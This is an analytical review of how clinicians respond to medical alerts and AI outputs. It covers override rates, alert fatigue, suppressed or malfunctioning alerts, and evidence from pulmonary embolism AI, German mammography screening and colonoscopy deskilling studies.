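The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and withheld a score only when it was wrong. No real system could do this, because a hospital's software has to rely on signs of uncertainty. It will hide some correct outputs, which would have helped clinicians, and show some wrong ones with confidence. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much abstention improves accuracy compared with showing everything.

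It is harder to say whether the experiment also exaggerates the misses. The withheld items were difficult for both clinicians and the AI. Without assistance, clinicians diagnosed 66% of them correctly, compared with 80% of the others. Sick patients entered this group only if the AI had rated them healthy, so many of them probably had reassuring X-rays and test results. A small rise in the cutoff could turn many such cases into misses. An ordinary rule based on uncertainty would defer more patients who looked borderline and fewer who looked clearly healthy, and a notice could have a larger or smaller effect on those cases.

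Because the rule was perfect, the notices also contained more information than anyone could have used. A clinician who knew that the AI deferred only when it was wrong should have distrusted whichever answer the X-ray and tests seemed to support. The ideal response calculated earlier is based only on how common disease was among the withheld items, which is the most a clinician could hope to learn about a real system.

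Doctors in the survey also could not order another test, ask a colleague or return to the patient two hours later, as they might when unsure in practice, and a wrong decision harmed nobody. Jabbour and colleagues point out that clinicians in a hospital may feel more pressure to be accurate and would need to be studied in real use. They also think formal training could reduce missed diagnoses by teaching users to keep considering a condition after the AI defers on it. Participants saw the notice for three patients at most, within about 20 minutes. Someone who used the tool every day would see it far more often, and might either learn what it means or stop reading it.

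## How clinicians respond to alerts in daily practice

Hospital records, unlike a 20-minute survey, can show how clinicians respond to alerts over months or years of treating real patients. Most studies of these records cover older software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings, and people often cite this as a reason to show fewer. The records reveal much less about how clinicians behave when no warning appears.

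### What an override rate measures

An override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without doing what the alert advises. Software logs every click, so researchers can calculate the rate from hundreds of thousands of alerts. In better studies, experts also review patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. In a few, they also check whether the patient was harmed.

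Whether a clinician clicks to accept or override an alert doesn't always reflect what they do next. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that doctors often accepted an alert and then placed the same order again, so it reclassified those cases as overrides. Clinicians can also override an alert that they take seriously. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode an alert for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 59.6% of the time, but their most common reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement.

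*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers on prescribing alerts, nine of which had usable numbers. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of alert, with the main exception being serious overdose warnings, of which they overrode only about a quarter. The figures have changed little since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

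Many of these overrides are good decisions. Nanji's team studied three years of alerts at one hospital, where clinicians overrode about 73% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged roughly 60% of the overrides appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) reports that nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidney function were not. The hospital used an old, homegrown system, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians overrode 60% of interaction alerts and that 68% of the overrides reviewed were appropriate. Across the studies in O'Sullivan's review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

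Doctors can read alerts carefully and still override most of them. In a study by Oppenheim's team, included in the review by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors overrode 68% of dosing alerts for patients with kidney problems but only 48% of the alerts that were correct. The review gives false-alert rates of 36.5% and 39% for the two studies that measured them, including this one. With either figure, the doctors must have overridden nearly every false alert to reach 68% overall. They were clearly not overriding alerts at random, although they also dismissed about half of the correct ones.

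Few studies follow patients long enough to look for harm. Only five of O'Sullivan's 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. In three older studies that van der Sijs and colleagues describe, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of those studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Small percentages can still involve many patients, since clinicians in Nanji's study overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. But an adverse event after an override may have had another cause, and some drugs cause harm even when prescribing them is the right choice.

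### Is it fatigue?

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure fatigue, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigued clinicians would be expected to override all types of alert at similar rates. If clinicians override some types much more than others, they may be misjudging particular alerts, or the alerts may be badly designed. Showing fewer alerts might then do little good and could leave dangerous prescriptions without a warning. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

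*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for fatigue: overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out the useful alerts, and desensitization, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The study used data from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, they received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

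Ancker and colleagues found that the typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of accepting each reminder was 30% lower for every additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. There was little sign that clinicians became desensitized to six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak only for a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because more of them had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

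These results support the overload explanation, but low acceptance could also cause the repeats. If a clinician dismisses a vaccine reminder, the patient still hasn't had the vaccine, so the same reminder may return at the next visit. Clinicians who dismiss more reminders would then see more repeats. The same problem affects *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which prescribers with more than 20 kidney-related alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. A prescriber who keeps renewing a prescription despite the warning will receive more warnings.

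Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which Baseman's team sent public health messages by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds of remembering a message's content were 41% lower. This is also only an association, because the trial compared delivery methods, not message volumes. Remembering a message is also different from acting on an alert.

If Ancker's estimate for reminder volume is causal, the practical effect is modest. A clinician who gets the median of 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 19.4% of them acts on 0.62 per visit. With one fewer reminder, acceptance would rise to about 28%, and the clinician would act on 0.61. Removing the reminder would have saved time without changing how much recommended care patients received, provided that it wasn't one the clinician would have acted on. Any benefit to patients would have to come from clinicians acting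 on more important reminders, since the number they act on would barely change.

Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians become desensitized to alerts. Ancker and colleagues mention an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But acceptance of some alerts holds steady for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes make them process certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these warnings every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, and about 96% otherwise. Clinicians may find an alert easier to dismiss when the patient seems to have tolerated the drug already.

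### Nurses and bedside alarms

Monitors that track heart rate, breathing and oxygen produce far more false alarms than most prescribing software. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in Philadelphia for a total of 210 hours (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, 2015). They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 13% of alarms about the child's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward.

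The researchers then measured how long nurses took to check on a child when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. The table shows the average times their statistical model estimated.

| Non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
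| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like the cry-wolf effect from the laboratory, but the slower average on the ward came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, the median response time was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than after fewer than 30. However, a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the under-30 group. Only 58 alarms fell into the ward's 80-or-more group, so a few busy nurses or restless children could account for much of this pattern.

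The study was too small to adjust for such differences. A nurse who knows that a wriggling baby keeps dislodging a sensor has a good reason not to hurry, and a nurse with several demanding patients may respond slowly for reasons unrelated to alarms. In a larger follow-up, the average response took over 10 minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017).

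Similar complaints come from hospitals that use wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

### The rollout of AI for pulmonary embolism

These studies concern what clinicians do after an alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) also covers cases that an AI did not flag. It uses 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs and kills more than 30% of untreated patients. In one health system, 389 radiologists read the scans between 2012 and 2024.

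Eight hospital sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Radiologists can therefore see a negative result, so it resembles the "normal" label in Bernstein's experiment more than a suppressed alert.

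On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But agreement would also be higher for negative results if radiologists never looked at the AI, because most patients have no embolism. According to the paper, AI of this kind typically detects 88% of embolisms and correctly clears 86% of scans without one. If 10% of patients have an embolism, a radiologist who was always right and ignored such an AI would agree with 41% of its positive results and 98.5% of its negative ones.

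Agreement on negative results also can't reveal missed embolisms. The approximate counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for the 53,880 scans with an AI result.

| | Radiologist reports an embolism | Radiologist reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **AI detects an embolism** | 4,800 | 940 |
| **AI detects none** | 850 | 47,300 |

If both the radiologist and the AI miss an embolism, the scan is counted as agreement, among the 47,300 that nobody independently checked. Suppose that every embolism reported by both was real and that every positive AI result the radiologists rejected was false. If the AI detects 88% of embolisms, it missed about 650, and the radiologists could have found them all, since they diagnosed 850 that the AI had not flagged. If it detects only 75%, it missed 1,600, and the radiologists also missed at least 750 of those. The counts in the table would be the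 same in both cases.

Follow-up scans are only a partial check. Of the patients whom both the radiologist and the AI had cleared, 3.5% had another scan within 30 days. In about 13% of those patients, the radiologist, the AI or both reported an embolism on the later scan. Some of these clots may have formed after the first scan, and patients who return are probably sicker than those who don't. A patient with a missed embolism might also recover, die or go to a different hospital without having another scan at the first one.

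The overall diagnosis rate barely changed, from 10.11% of scans before the AI to 10.25% after. The AI may have had little effect, or radiologists may have found more embolisms on flagged scans and fewer on the others. The mix of patients also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would easily explain. The change in patients and the COVID-19 pandemic are possible reasons, so the increase is not good evidence that the AI caused harm, but the mortality figures can't rule out harm either.

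Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the average roughly stabilized. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to defer to it too readily. Fear of being sued for contradicting a correct alert could also have lowered the rejection rate. Rates varied widely among radiologists, and some still rejected about half of the positive results after five years.

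When radiologists rejected a positive AI result and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI reported an embolism on the second scan 31% of the time. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, although, judging from the percentages, there were only about 26 such patients.

Over the same period, radiologists continued to diagnose an embolism in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had cleared. That rate should have fallen if they had come to rely much more on the AI's negative results. It fell for radiologists in the middle of the range, but not clearly on average, which is mildly reassuring about the period after the AI arrived. There is no comparable rate for the period before, because the AI had not processed those scans. Researchers could run it on them now and see how often radiologists, working without it, had found embolisms on scans it would have cleared.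 A higher rate before the AI arrived would suggest that the grey marker leads to misses.

### Predicting the effect of withheld alerts

Override studies leave out patients for whom no alert appeared, who matter most for silent suppression, because an override rate is a share of the alerts that did appear. In alarm research terms, it measures compliance but not reliance. Van der Sijs and colleagues include dangerous orders with no alert in their flowchart of prescribing, where these orders lead straight to a medication error. Their override rates don't measure how often that happens, or whether doctors check an order less carefully because no warning appears.

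Frequent overrides might even protect patients when the software gives no alert, since clinicians who distrust it have less reason to feel reassured. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study, said of ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This is only one interview, but it fits the laboratory finding that false alarms make people less likely to trust the absence of an alarm.

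The records suggest that if a hospital removed poor alerts, clinicians would respond to more of the remaining ones, and faster. The results for Ancker's reminders, Bonafide's alarms and Baseman's messages all support this prediction, but they are associations that could have other causes. Van der Sijs and colleagues saw no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate across the studies they reviewed, but those studies were few and covered very different systems.

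Even this prediction needs a careful test, because removing poor alerts automatically lowers the override rate. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists override 98% of 900 poor alerts and 50% of 100 good ones, for example, their override rate is 93%. Removing 600 of the poor alerts lowers the rate to 86%, even if the pharmacists respond to the remaining alerts as before. Researchers therefore need to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

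In the 1,000-patient hospital described earlier, doctors can miss more diagnoses even as overrides improve. The table compares showing alerts for all uncertain patients with silently suppressing those alerts. It assumes that doctors know the risk behind each alert or silence and set ideal cutoffs.

| Patients with pneumonia | Number | Missed if uncertain cases trigger alerts | Missed under silent suppression |
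|---|---|---|---|
| Alert in both designs | 60 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Alert suppressed | 25 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
| No alert in either design | 15 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| **Total (rounded)** | **100** | **13** | **18** |

With fewer and better alerts, doctors treat almost every pneumonia patient who still has an alert, as we would expect from the override research. They also miss fewer of the 15 patients the AI never flagged, because the absence of an alert is now less reassuring. But they miss about 10 more of the patients whose alerts the software suppressed. The override rate falls from 30% to 8%, while missed pneumonias rise from 13 to 18. A hospital that judged the change by its override rate would consider it a success, and would learn of the additional misses only by following up patients who had no alert.

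## What happened when alerts or AI support were removed

Hospitals sometimes switch alerts off on purpose, and sometimes alerts fail by accident. Researchers can then see how clinicians treat real patients without a familiar warning. Few of these cases involve AI that withholds uncertain outputs. Clinicians knew about the change in some cases but not in others, which matters because the theory predicts the most misses when doctors don't know the alerts have stopped and keep trusting the system.

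### Warnings switched off on purpose

Clinicians override most drug warnings, so an obvious remedy is to switch off the ones they override most. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked whether a hospital could do this safely. Clinicians there overrode 1,963 drug interaction warnings in one month, and 24 different warnings accounted for 72% of them. The researchers asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists whether the hospital could turn off each of those 24 for everybody without endangering patients.

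The 24 respondents did not unanimously support removing any warning, and at most 13 agreed on the same one. Most wanted fewer alerts, but their reasons often applied only to their own work. Some said that a warning was already well known, but surgeons may not know what cardiologists do. Others said that staff already monitored the effects of the drug combination, but only some parts of the hospital did this routinely. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggest studying narrower rules, such as showing a warning less intrusively as long as staff are measuring the patient's blood levels and the results stay within limits.

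Hospitals can avoid the problem by removing alerts that hardly anyone needs. The hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* dropped two types of alert after judging that omitting them posed minimal risk. One of them only told doctors that a drug was powerful. Removing such alerts can save time, but it provides little evidence about missed diagnoses.

A larger test came in December 2017, when the health system Kaiser Permanente removed a warning in Southern California but kept it in Northern California. The warning told doctors not to give cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The region's infectious disease leaders had reviewed the research and decided the warning was out of date. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) compared the two regions using 10.7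 million courses of antibiotics.

In the south, cephalosporins rose from 17.9% to 27.0% of the antibiotic courses given to patients with a penicillin allergy, compared with a rise from 15.3% to only 16.2% in the north. Doctors in the south still seem to have taken the allergy into account. Excluding penicillin, which patients with the allergy rarely receive, cephalosporins made up 28% of their courses after the change, compared with 37% for patients without the allergy.

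Macy and colleagues found no significant increase in severe allergic reactions, failed treatments, infections or deaths, although for most outcomes they could not rule out an increase of about 10%. They followed up patients whether or not an alert had appeared, which studies of alerts rarely do. They do not report whether the health system told doctors about the change. Telling them may not have mattered much in this case, because without the warning doctors were more willing to write prescriptions that were generally safe, but the same response to losing a correct warning would have harmed patients.

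A single hospital would struggle to detect such harm. *Drug drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) reviewed 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals, before and after they replaced paper charts with an electronic system that had no interaction alerts. About 70% of the patients received drugs that could interact, but an expert panel found that interactions harmed only 11 patients (0.9%) during their stay. A hospital would need to review about 2,600 admissions before removing its alerts and another 2,600 afterward to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 8,600 in each period to detect a 50% increase. A hospital that removes some alerts and sees no rise in harm over a few months has therefore learned very little about rare errors.

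### A lower alarm limit in the recovery room

The best evidence that equipment that sounds fewer alarms can harm patients comes from a randomized trial of pulse oximeters. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It sounds an alarm when the reading falls below a set limit. In *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) randomly assigned patients recovering from surgery to a limit of 90% or 85%.

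| | Limit of 90% | Limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 320 | 327 |
| Alarms | 1,007 | 395 |
| Share of alarms that were false | 33% | 28% |
| Patients at or below 90% saturation for over a minute | 11% | 20% |
| Patients at or below 85% saturation for over a minute | 2% | 6% |

The lower limit cut alarms by 61%, removing about 390 genuine alarms and about 220 false ones, and nearly twice as many patients spent more than a minute with low oxygen. By the usual measures of alert quality, the change was still an improvement, because there were fewer alarms and a slightly larger share of them were genuine.

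Some of that increase is unsurprising, since the lower limit triggered no alarm for patients whose saturation was between 85% and 90%. The result for more severe cases is more informative because the alarm was set to sound at that level in both groups. Even so, about 19 patients in the group with the lower limit spent over a minute at or below 85%, compared with about 6 in the other group. The higher limit probably let staff help patients before their oxygen fell further. Staff might also have checked patients less often when the monitors were quiet. The trial cannot separate these explanations, and its abstract does not state whether staff knew which limit applied to each patient. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few severe cases, and the risk with the lower limit could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3 times as high.

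The monitors recorded low oxygen whether or not an alarm sounded, so the trial could detect harm even when alarms were suppressed. However, it measured how long patients went without enough oxygen, not whether clinicians missed a diagnosis. It also suppressed alarms based on severity, whereas a selective AI withholds alerts when it is uncertain, and those alerts may be less likely to be correct than the alarms suppressed in the trial.

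Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman also calculated from the recordings that keeping the limit at 90% but waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have removed 60% of the alarms, about as many as the lower limit did. The delay would mainly have silenced brief dips, while a patient with a lasting problem would still have triggered an alarm 15 seconds later. They did not test the delay on staff, so their estimate, like the simulations of selective prediction, leaves out any change in how people behave when there are fewer alarms.

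### Alerts that stopped working

Software faults come closest to silent suppression, because an alert disappears without announcement. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which stopped alerts from appearing.

The first case involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The hospital's software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year without a test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. It still appeared for patients who had the old code, so the number of reminders declined gradually as patients with the new code replaced them. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed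 to appear during a demonstration. The team estimates that the software had failed to show about 9,800 reminders.

The second fault affected a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left the required values blank, so the rule could never be true. The reminder failed for 850 days, and the team estimates that about 177,000 alerts were never generated. The number of children affected was much smaller because the software could generate the same alert several times during one visit.

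Faults that produced extra alerts were discovered much sooner. After one software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately. In a small survey of hospital information officers, 27 of 29 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. But users are less likely to report a missing alert than a wrong one, so a hospital that relies on complaints will tend to overlook the faults that cause misses. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more malfunctions from a range of healthcare organizations, again including alerts that failed to appear, so such failures are not limited to one hospital's homemade software.

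The Boston team did not measure whether doctors ordered fewer thyroid or lead tests while the reminders were missing. Many of the missing reminders would have made no difference, because the doctor would have remembered the test anyway or dismissed the reminder. Some users may also have noticed the faults. Wright and colleagues write that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers did not.

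The fault in the lead reminder for two-year-olds would make a good natural experiment because similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working. Researchers could compare lead testing among two-year-olds with testing at the other ages before, during and after the fault. If testing fell only among two-year-olds and recovered when the reminder returned, the missing alert would be the likely cause. To learn whether doctors had come to depend on the reminder, researchers would also need testing rates from before the hospital introduced it. A fall below the original rate would mean that doctors had stopped checking for themselves, while a fall back to it would mean only that they had lost a useful prompt.

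### Three kinds of output in German breast screening

In PRAIM, the German mammography study described earlier, radiologists worked in routine practice with an AI that tagged some exams "normal" and left uncertain ones unclassified. The radiologists knew what the tags meant. For highly suspicious exams, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist had first read the exam without help and judged it unsuspicious.

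Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal", 30 seconds on unclassified exams and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. So they did not rush through the unclassified exams as if the AI had cleared them. But the researchers could not measure reading times without AI, and exams tagged "normal" are probably easier to read, so the times don't show whether the tag made radiologists hurry or its absence made them more careful.

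The control group offers a better clue. The AI processed those exams too, but neither of the two radiologists reading each exam submitted the report through the AI viewer. The rates below come from the study's published counts.

| AI's result | Group | Recalled per 1,000 exams | Cancers found per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | Read with AI | 12.3 | 0.13 |
| | Control | 10.8 | 0.23 |
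| Not tagged "normal" | Read with AI | 91.6 | 15.7 |
| | Control | 69.9 | 12.5 |

Among exams without a "normal" tag, radiologists using AI recalled more women and found more cancers, as the theory predicts when readers know that a missing tag means a higher risk. The safety net accounts for some of the extra cancers, but even without all 204 that Eisemann and colleagues attribute to it, the detection rate would be 13.7 per 1,000, compared with 12.5 in the control group.

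Among exams tagged "normal", radiologists using AI found 20 cancers. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. Some radiologists may have trusted the tag and overlooked cancers they would otherwise have seen. If so, they should also have recalled fewer women, but recalls were slightly higher. The gap of 16 cancers is also just small enough that it could be due to chance.

All these comparisons have a serious selection problem because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each exam. Some read the "normal" exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. Radiologists might also have switched when they noticed something odd in a "normal" exam, which would have moved cancers into the control group. The AI group also included many exams read by radiologists who tend to recall more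 women. Its overall recall rate was 16% higher than the control group's, but 2.5% lower after the researchers adjusted for who read each exam and for the AI's result.

With the same adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Any extra misses among "normal" exams were small by comparison, since sixteen cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group would be about 0.06 per 1,000. Some over-reliance on a system's reassuring outputs is tolerable if very few sick patients receive them. Silent suppression is riskier because it adds patients with uncertain results, who are more likely to be sick, to the group that appears cleared.

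The safety net results also suggest how many cancers radiologists might miss if confident alerts were withheld. The AI rated 3,959 exams in its group as highly suspicious, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to the 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. The count of 204 may be slightly too high as an estimate of missed cancers, because two radiologists read every exam and the other one might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

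Showing the alert only after the first reading also prevents radiologists from taking its absence as reassurance while they read, because no exam has an alert at that point.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Finding adenomas more often is associated with fewer later cancers, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

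*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers began using it in some procedures. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

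If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, misses increased greatly. For example, if 40% of patients had an adenoma, the doctors missed 29% of those patients before the AI arrived and 44% afterward. The detection rate counts only correct detections, so it can't show whether the doctors searched less well or became more willing to dismiss what they saw.

The main objection is that the two periods may have differed in other ways. The review mentions longer-term trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. Doctors might also have chosen to use AI on patients who seemed more likely to have polyps, leaving lower-risk patients for the colonoscopies without it. But the mix would have had to change a great deal to explain the whole result. In a Norwegian study, experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in about 50% of patients having check-ups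 after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 27% of those with symptoms. At those rates, about a quarter of all patients would have had to shift from the first group to the second to lower detection by 6 points. Even when the Polish team adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived.

The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion. The researchers followed 13 doctors before and during their use of AI, and after taking it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

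| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. But these doctors had not benefited from the AI, which suggests that they relied on it very little and that removing it would have little effect. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the result for that group is imprecise.

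The two studies may not conflict. The odds of detection fell by 31% in Poland, after adjustment for other factors, and by 7%, without adjustment, among the experienced doctors in Norway. Both estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference. Another possible reason, according to Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill or attention may fade once doctors stop using AI.

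The Polish situation is closer to selective prediction, in which clinicians move between patients with and without AI output. But in both countries the doctors knew when the AI was off, so they had no reason to be reassured when no mark appeared. If the Polish result is real, it probably reflects a change in how the doctors searched. Telling clinicians that the AI has abstained might not prevent that kind of miss.

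Other evidence suggests that working with AI does not necessarily make people worse without it. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura's team in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, although the study followed only six doctors. Doctors normally improve with practice, which can hide a small loss of skill in studies that last for years.

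### Counting misses when no alert appears

Most studies of alerts would not detect an increase in misses because they do not check what happened to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 randomized trials and 56 before-and-after or time-series studies. Of these 69 studies, 58 did not report patient outcomes. They measured what doctors prescribed, which is easier to extract from the records.

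Studies that do check outcomes often focus on patients who had an alert, because the software keeps a list of them. This creates verification bias, since researchers undercount the disease in unflagged patients when they look for it less often in that group. If researchers audited only the patients with alerts in the 1,000-patient hospital, suppression would appear to have reduced misses, although it had increased them.

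In cancer screening, missed cases can take years to appear. PRAIM counted cancers that doctors found after a woman's screening exam, allowing at least 200 days for the records to arrive. It has not yet counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Eisemann and colleagues expect those results only after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the data cannot distinguish a healthy breast from one with a cancer that the AI tagged "normal" and both radiologists passed.

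Longer follow-up can considerably change estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tracked women in England's screening program for 39 months after almost 116,000 mammograms. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of only 44% when measured against all the cancers that had appeared by then. Many of the other cancers were probably invisible or not yet present at the time of the mammogram. But Google's AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers on the original images, so some may have been visible.

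Software can record the alerts it hides, so hospitals can find out whether suppressed alerts lead to misses without following up every patient. The clinics in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* used such a record to test an alert about antibiotics for sinus infections. At first, the alert fired 3,137 times without any doctor seeing it. During that period, 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment, compared with 30% once doctors could see the alert.

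A similar record would make searching for misses much more efficient. In the 1,000-patient hospital, 895 patients have no alert under silent suppression, and doctors miss about 17 pneumonias among them. About 11 of those are among the 160 patients whose alerts the software suppressed, so the hospital would find nearly two-thirds of these misses by following up just those 160. It could also review a random sample of the other 735 patients to estimate the number of remaining misses.

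The sinus study did not test silent suppression, because doctors had never seen the alert during the silent period and so could not take its absence as a sign that all was well. To measure that effect, a hospital would have to hide some alerts while showing others, then compare the care of patients whose alerts it hid with that of similar patients treated before the system was introduced.
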